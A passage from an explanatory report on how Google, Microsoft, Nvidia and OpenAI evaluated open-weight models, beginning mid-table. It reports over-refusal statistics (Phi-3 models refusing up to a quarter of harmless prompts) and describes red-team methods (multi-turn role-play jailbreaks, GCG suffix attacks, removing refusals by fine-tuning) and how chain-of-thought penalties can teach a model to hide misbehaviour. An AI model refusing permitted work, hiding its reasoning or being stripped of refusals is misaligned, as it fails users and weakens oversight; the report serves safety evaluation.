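| Participants who clicked the link | 34% | 18% | 36% |
| Participants who ran the code | 11% | 14% | 17% |

Gemma 2 did better than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model of Google's first Gemini generation, on the easier hacking challenges and the self-proliferation milestones. Neither model posed much danger at these tasks, but an open model can overtake a closed flagship from the same company soon after the flagship's release.

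Google also tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, using multiple-choice questions. This format suits open models because a model is less likely to refuse when it only has to pick an answer. But it tests whether the model recognises facts, not whether it could help a novice whose experiment has gone wrong. Riviere and colleagues described Gemma's knowledge as low without giving a score or saying what score would have counted as high, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

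All these tests used the instruction-tuned models as released. Google did not report results for any version with refusals removed or hacking skill improved. OpenAI later criticised developers for testing only the version they release.

The paper does not mention Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which was already in place. The tests nonetheless covered three of the framework's four original areas, leaving out machine-learning research. Google compared Gemma's scores with Gemini's but not with any Critical Capability Level. The results show that Gemma 2 was worse at hacking than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but not how close either model was to a level Google would have considered dangerous.

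### Gemma 3: a better model and fewer tests

Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, in four sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Most could also interpret images. In *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google wrote that publishing weights called for rigorous risk assessment because it is irreversible. Google also explained why it had tested Gemma 3 less than the previous model.

Google reasoned that "thoroughly evaluating a more capable model often provides sufficient assurance for less capable ones". It therefore chose what it called a streamlined set of evaluations and reserved in-depth tests of dangerous capabilities for models that might pose a heightened risk. It also cited the need to balance development speed with targeted testing.

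The one exception was a test of Gemma 3's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, which Google ran because the model had improved at science and mathematics. Google again used multiple-choice questions, and again described the knowledge as low without publishing scores. In the other safety test, which measured refusals, Google sent the model many synthetic hostile prompts, and human raters judged whether the answers broke Google's content policies. Google reported a low rate of violations but gave no figure.

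| Reported in the technical report | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | No | Yes, with scores | No |
| Self-proliferation | No | Yes, with scores | No |
| Persuasion | No | Yes, with scores | No |
| Weapons knowledge | No | "Low", no scores | "Low", no scores |
| A maliciously fine-tuned version | No | No | No |
| Frontier Safety Framework named | No | No | Yes |
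| Effect on overall risk | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

Google's argument from the stronger model is reasonable up to a point. In the same report, Gemini 2.0 Pro outscored the largest Gemma 3 on all ten general benchmarks Google reported. If thorough testing had shown that Gemini 2.0 Pro could not do some dangerous task, Gemma 3 as shipped probably couldn't do it either.

But Google did not name the more capable model or give any results for it, so readers cannot check the first half of the argument. The argument also provides little evidence about a modified Gemma. If Google tested Gemini only as a hosted product, the results would not show what Gemma could do after an attacker fine-tuned it.

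It is also odd that Google repeated its test of weapons knowledge for Gemma 3 but not its hacking challenges. Between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, the 27-billion-parameter model's score rose from 55.6 to 89.0 per cent on MATH, from 34.3 to 42.4 per cent on graduate-level science questions, and from 20.4 to 29.7 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. If better science was a reason to repeat the weapons test, better programming was an equally good reason to repeat the hacking challenges, especially as the previous model had solved nearly half of the easiest set. Google already had those challenges and they were automated, whereas repeating the persuasion studies would have meant recruiting volunteers again.

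Gemma 3's report is the first of the three to name the Frontier Safety Framework. Google said its streamlined testing upheld the framework's commitments, but did not say which Critical Capability Levels it had considered or how far below them it believed Gemma 3 was. Google presumed that Gemma 3 was safe enough on hacking, and tested the model's weapons knowledge in the form it released.

### Were stronger open models already available?

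Google argued in almost the same words for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 that one more release would hardly change the overall risk, because many larger open models already existed. For Gemma 2, Riviere and colleagues described those models as "larger and more powerful", but the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* called them "larger powerful open models".

Google may not have meant anything by the edit, but the new wording fits its own figures better. Both reports include ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. Gemma 2 27B was rated 1218, below at least three open models, the highest of which was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 1262. Gemma 3 27B was rated 1338 in preliminary results. Many larger open models were available in March 2025, but the only open model rated higher was DeepSeek-R1, at 1363. Llama 3.1 405B was well behind at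 1269.

Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, which is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Gemma 3 did much worse on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, answering 10 per cent of questions correctly compared with 44.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Pro. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, very likely knew more about pathogens and toxic chemicals than Gemma 3 did. Google's verdict is therefore plausible for weapons knowledge. It is harder to assess for hacking, which depends more on reasoning and programming, and Google published no comparison with rival open models on any dangerous skill.

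Google also left hardware out of its argument. The largest Gemma 3 takes up 14.1 gigabytes in its most compressed form, not counting the additional memory it needs to run, so it can run on a good home computer. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs far more expensive equipment. For someone who could only run small models, the relevant comparison was with other small models, and Gemma 3 was a real improvement on those.

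In both reports, Google also said it had received no reports of malicious use of Gemma. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone who misuses a downloaded copy is unlikely to report it.

### Phi-3: Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Microsoft put a lot of work into making its Phi models refuse harmful requests, and described that work in more detail than Google did.

The Phi-3 models appeared in April 2024 with 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the smallest could run on a phone. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, described how Microsoft repeatedly looked for harmful behaviour and trained it away, which they called a "break-fix" cycle. Each round had five stages:

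1. Staff assembled examples of safe behaviour, adapting public datasets and writing new examples to address faults found in the previous round.
2. They trained the model on these examples mixed with ordinary ones, first by having it imitate good answers and then by showing it pairs of better and worse answers.
3. They ran safety benchmarks, checked that the model had not become less useful, and picked the most promising versions.
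4. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which worked independently of the training team, attacked those versions.
5. Staff used the results to identify the remaining weaknesses, and the cycle began again.

The red team imitated two kinds of attacker. The "low-skilled adversary" simply asked for harmful content. The "intermediate adversary" used well-known jailbreaks, disguised requests in simple codes, or led the model towards a harmful request over several messages. The team automated much of this, with GPT-4 playing the attacker in some of the longer conversations. It also ran the same attacks on three other open models for comparison.

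Microsoft gave the Phi-3 models the red team's prompts before and after several rounds of the cycle, and the amount of harmful content they produced fell by 75 per cent on average. This figure probably overstates how well the models would resist new attacks, because Microsoft had trained them partly on weaknesses that the same team had found.

A public benchmark called XSTest tests whether this training makes a model refuse harmless requests. It contains 200 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 that sound alarming but are harmless.

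| Model | Refused harmful prompts | Refused harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small (7B) | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |

Phi-3-small refused nearly all the harmful prompts, but also about a quarter of the harmless ones. Meta's Llama 3 struck a much better balance between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. Mistral 7B and Microsoft's previous model, Phi-2, refused almost nothing, so anyone who wanted a small model that would answer harmful questions could already download one without fine-tuning a Phi-3.

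In August 2024, Microsoft added the Phi-3.5 models, which handled more languages. The red team tested the larger of them, Phi-3.5-MoE, in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Microsoft reported that the model withstood common jailbreaks in all four languages, but that a role-playing attack spread over several messages still got it to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in each of them.

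### What the break-fix cycle leaves out

The red team looked for content about phishing and cybersecurity, hate speech, violence, sex, bias and current events. These categories came from Microsoft's general standard for responsible AI and describe things a chatbot shouldn't write. Haider and colleagues did not measure whether Phi-3 could break into a computer, help someone make a weapon or carry out a long task by itself. A model fails a refusal test if it agrees to write a phishing email, whether or not the email would fool anyone.

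To calculate the 75 per cent reduction, Microsoft had to test the models as they were before safety training. An attacker who removes that training ends up with something similar, so Microsoft came closer to testing hostile modification than it may have realised. It counted how often these versions produced harmful content. With little extra work, it could also have measured how useful that content was, which would have been far more valuable to know for a model with published weights. The paper has no results for a version trained to be dangerous.

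The cycle was still useful in practice. Most people who download Phi-3 are ordinary developers who want a chatbot that won't insult their customers, and the refusals work as intended for them. Microsoft told these developers to test the model for their own purposes and add further safeguards, including by fine-tuning it.

Microsoft's conclusion about the overall risk was similar to Google's. It said that releasing Phi-3 would not meaningfully affect marginal risk, because larger AI models and other information were already available. The paper does not compare dangerous capabilities to support this claim, but the claim was probably right for models of this size in spring 2024.

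### Phi-4: red-teaming without weapons tests

Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024. According to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the AI Red Team spent two weeks testing it, again as both ordinary and hostile users. The model behaved much like the Phi-3 family. The team found several risky behaviours, which Microsoft addressed with more safety training. The team also judged that the model had strong defences against jailbreaks, coded prompts and longer conversations.

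One of the attacks used GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of seemingly random characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. The team found such strings for Phi-3-medium and tried them on Phi-4, where they did not work. That result would be reassuring for a closed model, because GCG needs access to a model's weights and an attacker would have to find the strings on an open model instead. But Phi-4's weights are public, so an attacker can use GCG to search for strings that work on Phi-4 itself.

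An outside study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), checked Microsoft's published material against promises AI companies made to the US government. It credited Microsoft for describing Phi-4's red-teaming, abilities, limitations and intended uses, but marked the company down on safety evaluations because the Phi-4 report contains no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

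Phi-3 and Phi-4 both came before Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, so leaving such tests out did not break the company's own rules. The framework covers these risks but would not have required the tests for a model of Phi's size.

### Nvidia: large open models with no flagship behind them

Nvidia had no closed model stronger than Nemotron, so it couldn't argue, as Google could with Gemma, that it had already tested a stronger model.

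Nemotron-4 340B, released in June 2024, was also much larger than any Gemma or Phi model. Nvidia trained it on 9 trillion tokens, according to *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). By the rule of thumb used earlier, this took about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, roughly eight times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model. That is above the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, although the Act's duties did not yet apply. Running the model required a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, which most casual misusers would not have had.

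Nvidia published a pre-trained model, an instruction-tuned model and a reward model, which scores other models' answers so that developers can train them to give better ones. The licence allowed people to modify and redistribute all three. Nvidia's main aim was to help developers produce artificial training data for smaller models, so it also released its training code and the system it had used to generate such data. These tools help people adapt a model to almost any purpose, including a hostile one.

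Nvidia did part of its safety work by choosing which prompts to train on. It took some from a public collection of real chatbot conversations, in which certain prompts were flagged as potentially unsafe. It removed the flagged prompts from the stage where the model learns to imitate answers, but kept them for the later stage, where the model learns from comparisons of better and worse answers, to teach it to tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

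The reward model scored 91.5 in the safety category of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, slightly behind the best competitor's 92.7. This score measures how well the reward model recognises a better answer, not how often Nemotron refuses harmful requests or what Nemotron could do for an attacker. Nvidia also had trained annotators grade the instruction-tuned model on 136 prompts in ten categories. This was mainly a test of quality, since adversarial prompts shared one category with reasoning puzzles.

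Nvidia wrote that it did not intend people to use the model to generate toxic or harmful content, but it could not enforce this on downloaded copies.

Nemotron-4 also shows that size is an unreliable guide to ability. It scored 1209 in the Chatbot Arena ratings that Riviere and colleagues published, slightly below Gemma 2 27B at 1218, despite having more than twelve times as many parameters. A developer who cites "larger" open models as evidence that a release adds little risk should therefore show that those models are also better at the dangerous task.

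In spring 2025, Nvidia built its next family of models from Meta's open Llama 3 models. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes three reasoning models, with 8, 49 and 253 billion parameters. Nvidia changed the Llama models' internal structure to make them faster, trained them further, and then improved their reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Nvidia considered the new models competitive with DeepSeek-R1, then among the strongest open models. It released them under a licence that allows commercial use, along with the data for the final stages of training.

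Both developers' assessments can miss models like these. Meta could test Llama only before Nvidia changed it, so Meta's results can't show what the changes added. Nvidia could reasonably presume that a derived model is about as safe as Llama if it is only faster or more compact, but Nvidia wanted these models to reason better. Even OpenAI's exemption for derived models does not cover an expected jump in capability, which is what Nvidia was trying to achieve.

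## 2019 to August 2025: how OpenAI came to test gpt-oss as an attacker would

OpenAI published no language-model weights while Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were publishing the models described above. Its last open language model had been GPT-2, which it released in stages in 2019 while watching for misuse. Before returning to open weights with gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI checked the release's safety in a new way, by trying to make the model dangerous.

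### GPT-2 and the staged release

GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, which was new in 2019. OpenAI thought the model would be useful but worried that people might misuse it, for example to write phishing emails. It therefore published a small version first and larger ones later, to give people time to study each version and discuss its effects before the next. OpenAI (2024) recalled that seeing no significant misuse gave it the confidence to publish the full model.

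A staged release gives some warning, because problems with a small model may show up before the larger one is public. But somebody has to notice the misuse, and if OpenAI had discovered serious misuse of the second version, it could have held back the third but not recalled the second.

In 2020, OpenAI sold access to its next model, GPT-3, rather than releasing the weights. It wanted the income and thought it could respond to misuse more easily if it controlled access. It later gave the example of state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, whom it had found and disrupted with Microsoft. It could not have done this if the hackers had been running their own copies. OpenAI did publish the weights of some other kinds of model, including Whisper, which transcribes speech.

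### What OpenAI told the US government in 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, was preparing a report for the president on AI models with widely available weights. The agency invited public comments until 27 March 2024, and OpenAI published its comment that day.

OpenAI argued that a rigorous assessment of an open release should test "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning. It said it already did some such testing, and pointed to its study of whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI quoted this passage and described it as a long-standing view.

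In the comment, OpenAI wanted developers to assess catastrophic risks only for highly capable models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create. It did not think anyone should expect this for cheaper models, because the tests could use up much of a small developer's budget and the risk seemed low, even allowing for better fine-tuning methods. OpenAI also conceded that the developer of an open model may be unable to rely on safeguards outside the model, but thought this mattered little while even OpenAI's own best models were not especially risky.

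Both reassurances were soon outdated. By August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI were warning that even small open models could reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Two delays in the summer of 2025

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began to talk about open weights again in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek impressed the industry with its open model R1. Asked on Reddit whether OpenAI would release weights, he said he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history". He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed with him and that the matter was not the company's highest priority, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded on his blog.

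Releasing an open model became a higher priority for OpenAI fairly quickly. According to ASCII.jp (2025), a Japanese technology site, on 31 March Altman promised an open language model, and he repeated the promise at the TED conference and before a US Senate committee.

He delayed the model twice. On 10 June he wrote that it would come later in the summer instead of that month. He did not mention safety, and said the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is delaying its next model*, 2025).

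A month later, Altman announced a second delay. OpenAI had planned to release the model the following week, but he said it needed time for additional safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, according to Observador's *OpenAI atrasa lançamento de modelo de IA devido a testes de segurança* (2025). He set no new date. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, in a post that BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes. His colleague Aidan Clark made the same point, using the software term for withdrawing support from an old product. "This one can't be deprecated," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

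Altman's announcement did not name the high-risk areas, but biology was very probably one of them. Days later, on 17 July, OpenAI published its safety report on ChatGPT agent, a closed product that carries out tasks on the web. The company treated the product as having High capability in biology and chemistry. Wallace and colleagues cite this as a reason it was especially important to examine gpt-oss's biological abilities. OpenAI could no longer assume that an open model was below the biology threshold just because it was less capable than the company's best closed product.

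OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b together on 5 August, less than four weeks after the second delay. With GPT-2, it had instead published a smaller model first.

### The safeguards OpenAI built into gpt-oss

OpenAI first filtered harmful material out of the training data, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. It reused filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

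Wallace and colleagues checked whether halving the datasets had made a difference. They trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini to stop refusing, then compared them on biology. OpenAI had not cut the biology data in this way for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. The two models did about equally well, and the researchers concluded that the reduction had brought no easy gains in safety. They saw a possible upside, that an attacker might not gain much by putting biology data back.

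This is consistent with the earlier evidence that filtering can protect a model well against hostile fine-tuning. A model can learn most of a subject from half the textbooks, so halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing the dangerous parts. The comparison is also rough, since gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in other ways.

The next safeguard was refusal training. OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety policies before it answers. It also trained gpt-oss to put instructions from the company running the model above those from an ordinary user. OpenAI found that gpt-oss as shipped resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, but was worse at keeping to this order of priority when users tried to get around it. OpenAI could not fully explain the difference. A business that builds a chatbot on gpt-oss therefore can't rely on its own instructions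 as much as OpenAI can with o4-mini, though it can fine-tune the model to resist the attacks it encounters.

OpenAI also put no direct training pressure on the chain of thought in either gpt-oss model. The chain of thought is the working that a reasoning model writes out before its answer, and it can reveal misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task. OpenAI avoided this pressure because a model penalised for bad thoughts during training may learn to leave them out of the text while continuing to misbehave.

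OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) shows the effect with an example. A developer tells the model not to use the number 5 and to substitute a decimal between 4 and 5. When a user asks it to count to five, the model's answer ends at "about 4.9", but its chain of thought uses 5 freely. The chain of thought can contain harmful or invented material for the same reason, so OpenAI advises developers not to show it to their users without filtering. Developers can still use it to monitor the model, but someone misusing a private copy won't.

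### Why a refusal rate was not enough

Wallace and colleagues wrote that when other developers had released open models, they had estimated the possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. The researchers accepted that refusal rates were useful but saw a key flaw in them, because they describe the version the developer released. A determined attacker would use a different version, with the refusals removed or with extra training in something harmful.

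Wallace and colleagues cite the papers on the first Gemma and on Meta's Llama 3. Their criticism is a little unfair to Google if it extends to Gemma 2, because the hacking and self-copying tests for that model measured what it could do. But Google still ran those tests on the released version, so they had the same flaw.

The gpt-oss results show that testing only the released version of a model can understate its abilities. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it always refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals, the model could answer many of the questions.

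For its own tests, OpenAI had already made "helpful-only" versions of closed models, including ChatGPT agent, that comply with requests the public versions refuse. Such a version reasonably approximates what a clever user could get from a closed model through jailbreaks. Someone who downloads a model can do more, because they can also train it to be better at a dangerous subject.

### The attacker OpenAI imagined

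Malicious fine-tuning combines anti-refusal training with training in a dangerous field. Wallace and colleagues point out that people could do the second kind of training by accident, since training a model in ordinary science or computer security may also make it more dangerous.

They imagined an attacker with these resources:

- technical skill and a good knowledge of machine learning
- strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning
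- the ability to collect training data on the harmful subject
- a large computing budget, for example a seven-figure sum in dollars

They also assumed that this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. An attacker who could do that would have little need for OpenAI's weights.

This attacker is much more capable than the novice in OpenAI's definition of High capability in biology, and the researchers note that a novice probably could not have assembled some of their training data. Testing both together still makes sense because a skilled team can share its modified model with novices.

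OpenAI took a copy of gpt-oss-120b saved near the end of its training and trained it further with reinforcement learning, using the same internal system it uses for its own reasoning models. The simulated attacker therefore probably had better tools than most real attackers would. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because it adds new abilities while largely preserving the model's reasoning. The part of the training meant to stop refusals brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero while preserving the model's general ability.

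The researchers expected targeted gains in the fields they trained gpt-oss in, rather than a dramatic improvement, because the model had already had a great deal of reinforcement learning before release. They also say they might have underestimated a real attacker, because their training data was fairly small and left out some skills, and their supporting software was simple.

OpenAI also had to consider whether publishing the method would help attackers. It decided to describe the training only in general terms and not to release the modified models.

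### What the attacker's budget would buy

OpenAI reports that the training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours. One H100-hour is an hour's work by a single Nvidia H100 processor. OpenAI does not put a price on the run, so the calculation needs an assumed one. At $2 an hour, the cost is

2.1 million hours × $2 = $4.2 million.

A seven-figure budget is $1 million to just under $10 million, so the assumed attacker has roughly as much money as the training run cost. This comparison does not depend much on the assumed price, because the run would cost a seven-figure sum at any price between about $0.48 and $4.76 an hour.

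| Assumed price per H100-hour | Cost of the run | Share that $1 million would cover | Share that $5 million would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2.1 million | 48% | 238% |
| $2 | $4.2 million | 24% | 119% |
| $4 | $8.4 million | 12% | 60% |

The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, needed slightly more than a tenth as many hours. An attacker with $1 million could pay for that run about twice at $2 an hour.

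Wallace and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. On these figures, it is doubtful that anyone near the upper end of the budget would lack the computing power, so the assumption depends largely on the attacker lacking expertise and data.

The $4.2 million figure leaves out salaries, data and all the experiments that came before the final run. It may also leave out the later reinforcement learning, which OpenAI describes as "high-compute", because OpenAI gives the 2.1 million hours in its account of pre-training. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman called the model "the result of billions of dollars of research" on the day of its release. He was promoting a product, but an outsider with $5 million clearly couldn't have repeated that research. By publishing the weights,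 OpenAI gave away the end product of the research, which would be worth much more to an attacker than the computing time.

If the assumption is wrong and the attacker could train a comparable model alone, OpenAI has overestimated how much the release helps that attacker, which is an error on the side of caution. But OpenAI may also have underestimated what the attacker could do with the model, because an attacker who can afford a large part of the original run can also afford a lot of extra pre-training to add knowledge that the model lacks. OpenAI tested mainly reinforcement learning, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more pre-training might have produced further gains.

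The calculation also shows that cost can be a poor guide to which models need assessing. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI wanted catastrophic-risk assessments for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. OpenAI assessed gpt-oss-120b even though the computing for it cost only about $4 million at the assumed price, which would have exempted the model unless the billions of dollars Altman mentioned count towards its cost.

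### One version for biology and one for hacking

OpenAI made separate versions of gpt-oss-120b for biology and cybersecurity. For the biology version, it put together tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with web browsing. It had earlier found that browsing substantially improved results on biological-risk tests.

For the cybersecurity version, OpenAI trained the model to solve capture-the-flag challenges, the type of exercise Google had used to test Gemma 2. The model worked in a coding environment where it could take many steps by itself.

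In biology, OpenAI worries that AI could give novices abilities they would otherwise lack. In cybersecurity, it expects most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to do more of what they already do. Help with coding alone would not change much for these attackers, so OpenAI wanted to know whether gpt-oss could carry out an attack by itself.

Wallace and colleagues focused on gpt-oss-120b because it was more capable than gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI therefore presumed that the results of hostile training on the larger model would also hold for the smaller one. For the reasons given earlier, this presumption is safer for biology, which depends more on factual knowledge, than for hacking.

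### Why OpenAI left out self-improvement

OpenAI did not make a malicious version of gpt-oss for AI self-improvement, the remaining area in its Preparedness Framework. Wallace and colleagues said this was because they considered the model far from High capability in this area and thought limited further training was unlikely to add much to the relevant abilities, which concern carrying out long tasks independently.

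The first reason can't explain the omission by itself. In the same paper, the researchers describe existing frontier models as solidly below the High threshold in cybersecurity too, yet they built a version of gpt-oss for hacking. The omission therefore depends mostly on their second reason, that fine-tuning would not help.

OpenAI did not test that claim directly, but the hacking experiment gives it some support. Extra training barely improved the model's hacking, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too early. The same weaknesses would probably hurt its AI research, and training it on research tasks might not fix them. Still, hacking challenges and research tasks are different kinds of work, and OpenAI had the means to test the claim directly.

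## August 2025: what the gpt-oss tests found and how the release was decided

After OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b dangerous, the model could give a lot of accurate information about biological threats. It was still much worse than experts at troubleshooting failed laboratory procedures, and it had hardly improved at hacking.

OpenAI published the results in the model card and in the paper by Wallace and colleagues. The two sets of scores are not exactly comparable, because Wallace and colleagues tested the near-final copy, which they considered similar in ability to the final model, while the card covers the release version. The scores below come from the paper unless attributed to the card.

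### The model as shipped

OpenAI first ran its usual tests on gpt-oss-120b with its safety training intact. It reports that this version scored below the levels that would indicate High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI tested refusals with long, realistic conversations because recent models got nearly perfect scores on its older prompts. It reported that, on requests about violent wrongdoing, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers 81.7 per cent of the time, gpt-oss-20b 74.4 per cent and o4-mini 84.5 per cent. Without fine-tuning, gpt-oss-20b was therefore noticeably easier to misuse than gpt-oss-120b.

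A model reaches High in AI self-improvement when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. gpt-oss-120b fixed 62.4 per cent of the real software faults in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, while o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable closed models, fixed 69.1 per cent. The gpt-oss models came within two points of o4-mini at reproducing code changes by OpenAI's staff. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss clearly lacked the abilities needed for High. They also mention a version with refusals removed and five benchmarks in this area, but the card presents only three.

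### OpenAI's four biology tests

The long-form risk questions cover the five stages of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work, and used another AI model to mark the answers. Human experts score about 20 per cent. The shipped gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, and the fully fine-tuned version scored 71.5 per cent. The three rival open models that OpenAI tested all scored above 66 per cent. The test is of limited use for judging how dangerous a model is, because the fine-tuned version and all three rivals scored more than three times as high as the experts.

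The tacit knowledge test consists of multiple-choice questions about things that people in the field know but seldom write down. Answering one may require tracking down a paper's authors or having tried the procedure. The questions were unpublished, so models could not have memorised them. OpenAI reports that an expert at the 80th percentile scores 63 per cent, and that taking the answer most experts chose for each question gives 80 per cent. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 75.7 per cent, above the strong individual expert but below the experts as a group.

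Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss beat o3 by one point here, but their chart shows o3 ahead, at 76.9, as does OpenAI's card. The gap is too small to matter much.

For ProtocolQA, OpenAI used 108 questions about published laboratory procedures. Each procedure contains a serious error. The model is told what went wrong and has to explain how to fix the error. OpenAI also gave the test to 19 scientists with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 28.2 per cent and o3 scored 39.2 per cent.

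The expert baseline is 54 per cent. OpenAI calls this a consensus score in the card, whereas Wallace and colleagues describe it as the accuracy of an expert at the 80th percentile. The two differ because a consensus combines the knowledge of several people. The verdict on gpt-oss is the same either way, since it also scored well below the median expert's score of 42 per cent. OpenAI kept ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment, despite a dispute with reviewers over whether it should count.

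**TroubleshootingBench.** Because models may have seen ProtocolQA's published procedures during training, OpenAI asked scientists to write down procedures they had used themselves and that weren't available online. The scientists then wrote questions in which someone gets a step wrong, for example by breaking up a tissue sample incorrectly. OpenAI kept 52 procedures and tested the models and 12 experts on one question per procedure.

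OpenAI used the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, 36.4 per cent, as its indicative threshold. That is about 19 of the 52 questions. The fine-tuned gpt-oss correctly answered the equivalent of about 13, and o3 about 17. With only 12 experts, the threshold depends heavily on how well the best two or three did, so a different group could have moved it by several points.

Wallace and colleagues charted the percentage scores below. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, like DeepSeek R1, are open models from Chinese companies.

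| | Long-form questions | Tacit knowledge | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | About 20 | 63 and 80 | 54 | 36.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b before fine-tuning | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, browsing | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Refusals removed, browsing, biology training | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
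| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 74.4 | 68.7 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 66.6 | 74.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 76.8 | 67.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, browsing | 72.0 | 76.9 | 39.2 | 32.2 |

### What the biology training added

Of the malicious fine-tuning stages in the table, removing refusals accounted for nearly all of the improvement on the long-form questions. On tacit knowledge, browsing added 8.4 points and the biology training added only 0.3.

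ProtocolQA is the most telling case because OpenAI had prepared for it specifically. In early experiments, gpt-oss was furthest behind the experts at debugging procedures, so OpenAI had o3 insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. METR (2025) lists this dataset among OpenAI's responses to outside reviewers, who had asked for training material closer to ProtocolQA. After fine-tuning, the model scored only 1.7 points higher on ProtocolQA than before.

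Perhaps the skill is hard to teach with this kind of training, or perhaps the data was poor. The experiment can't show which. If the data was the problem, an attacker with access to a real laboratory's records could do better than OpenAI did.

Wallace and colleagues also asked the model each question many times and took its most common answer. This did not improve its score on tacit knowledge, so an attacker would gain little in that area by spending more on computing.

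### SecureBio's tests

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, on four more sets of questions. These cover dangerous human pathogens, basic molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting, and what SecureBio calls world-class biology (questions that only a few experts could answer).

The virology test is the closest to laboratory work. SecureBio says it covers subjects such as isolating viruses, altering them genetically and growing tissue. SecureBio chose methods that people could use to help or to harm, and left out overtly hazardous material. Human experts average 22 per cent on the original test, which includes images. The gpt-oss models can't interpret images, so OpenAI used only the 101 questions that don't need them, and the human average is not directly comparable with the models' scores.

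Wallace and colleagues report that on average the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. To represent R1 with browsing, they used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product apparently built on R1. They did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen 3, which came out after SecureBio had finished.

An unsigned online summary of the paper by Wallace and colleagues gives individual scores, but they are second-hand and don't include a virology score for o3.

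| | Virology | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | World-class biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, refusals removed | 42.2 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 42.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, fully fine-tuned | 36.4 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 47.9 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 26.7 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 44.8 | 50.6 | 44.3 | 43.1 |
| o3, refusals removed, browsing | Not given | 49.0 | 47.5 | 54.8 |

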